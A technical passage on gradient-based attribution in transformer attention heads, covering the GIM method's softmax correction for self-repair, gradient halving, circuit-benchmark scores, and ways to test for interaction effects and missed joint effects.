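Edin and colleagues correct for self-repair by changing only the backward pass. They divide the scores by 2 before recomputing the softmax and use the flatter weights in its derivative. In the three-token example, the weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the derivative rises from 0.005 to 0.031, leaving out the constant factor from the division by 2. This makes the attention look more important, but the derivative is still far smaller than the 0.99 drop from removing both tokens.

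Their full method, GIM, also treats the normalisation divisor as a constant and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, including attention weights and values. They justify the halving with a product $QK$ in which $Q = 4X$, $K = 5X$ and $X = 3$. Setting $X$ to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360. The halved gradient is exact in this case because the change removes the whole input. If $X$ doubles instead, the product rises by 540, and the halved gradient predicts a rise of only 180. Halving also makes the prediction worse in the two-token head when token 1 moves to $(1, 1)$, because the interaction there adds to the change. Edin and colleagues call the halving an oversimplification.

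One metric in a benchmark for finding circuits measures how much of the model's performance a circuit preserves, averaged over circuits of different sizes. GIM scored 2.13 on average on this metric, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method tested on every task and 0.93 for ordinary gradients. GIM and the best earlier method tied on a second metric, which ignores whether a component helps or hurts.

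The softmax correction probably isn't the main reason for this success. Edin and colleagues also tested rankings of input tokens by replacing the top-ranked tokens and measuring how much the model's output changed. For Gemma-2 2B on a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the softmax correction from GIM lowered the score from 0.59 to 0.53, while removing the halving lowered it to 0.09. Removing the softmax correction lowered the score in only 17 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, mostly by 0.05 or less. So self-repair occurs in these models, but the benchmark results don't show that it is a major source of error.

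### Tests for an understated pattern term

We can find the interaction by comparing the two experiments with frozen and imported patterns from the previous section. When token 1 of the original two-token head moves to $(1, 1)$, the output changes by $(0.25,\ 0.25)$. It changes by $(0,\ 0.25)$ if we keep the old pattern, and by $(0.25,\ -0.25)$ if we apply the new pattern to the old values. These two changes add up to $(0.25,\ 0)$, so the interaction is the remaining $(0,\ 0.25)$. *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives* writes this test as a combination of four outputs, one for each pairing of old or new weights with old or new values. We can't separate the interaction from the pattern piece with only the normal run and the frozen run.

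For a head that may switch, the simplest test is to recompute its attention weights after the full change and compare them with the first-order prediction. Repeating this for changes of several sizes shows where the switch happens. If we don't have a particular change in mind, $g/\|r_i\|$ is the distance a source would have to move to match the top token's attention score.

To detect self-repair, we have to remove the scores of several attended tokens together and compare the effect with the sum of the effects of removing each score separately. Whether the joint effect is the relevant one depends on the change we want to understand. Edin and colleagues assume that a change earlier in the model always affects all the interacting scores, but acknowledge that this assumption may fail.

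For a whole model, Kramár and colleagues propose replacing random subsets of the components their method ranked as unimportant, which gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the method missed. But this limit assumes that the effects of the components in a subset roughly add up, which is not true of self-repair. If each component has a 1% chance of being in a subset, two particular components, such as two keys, appear together in only one subset in 10,000 on average, so the test can easily miss a pair that matters only jointly.
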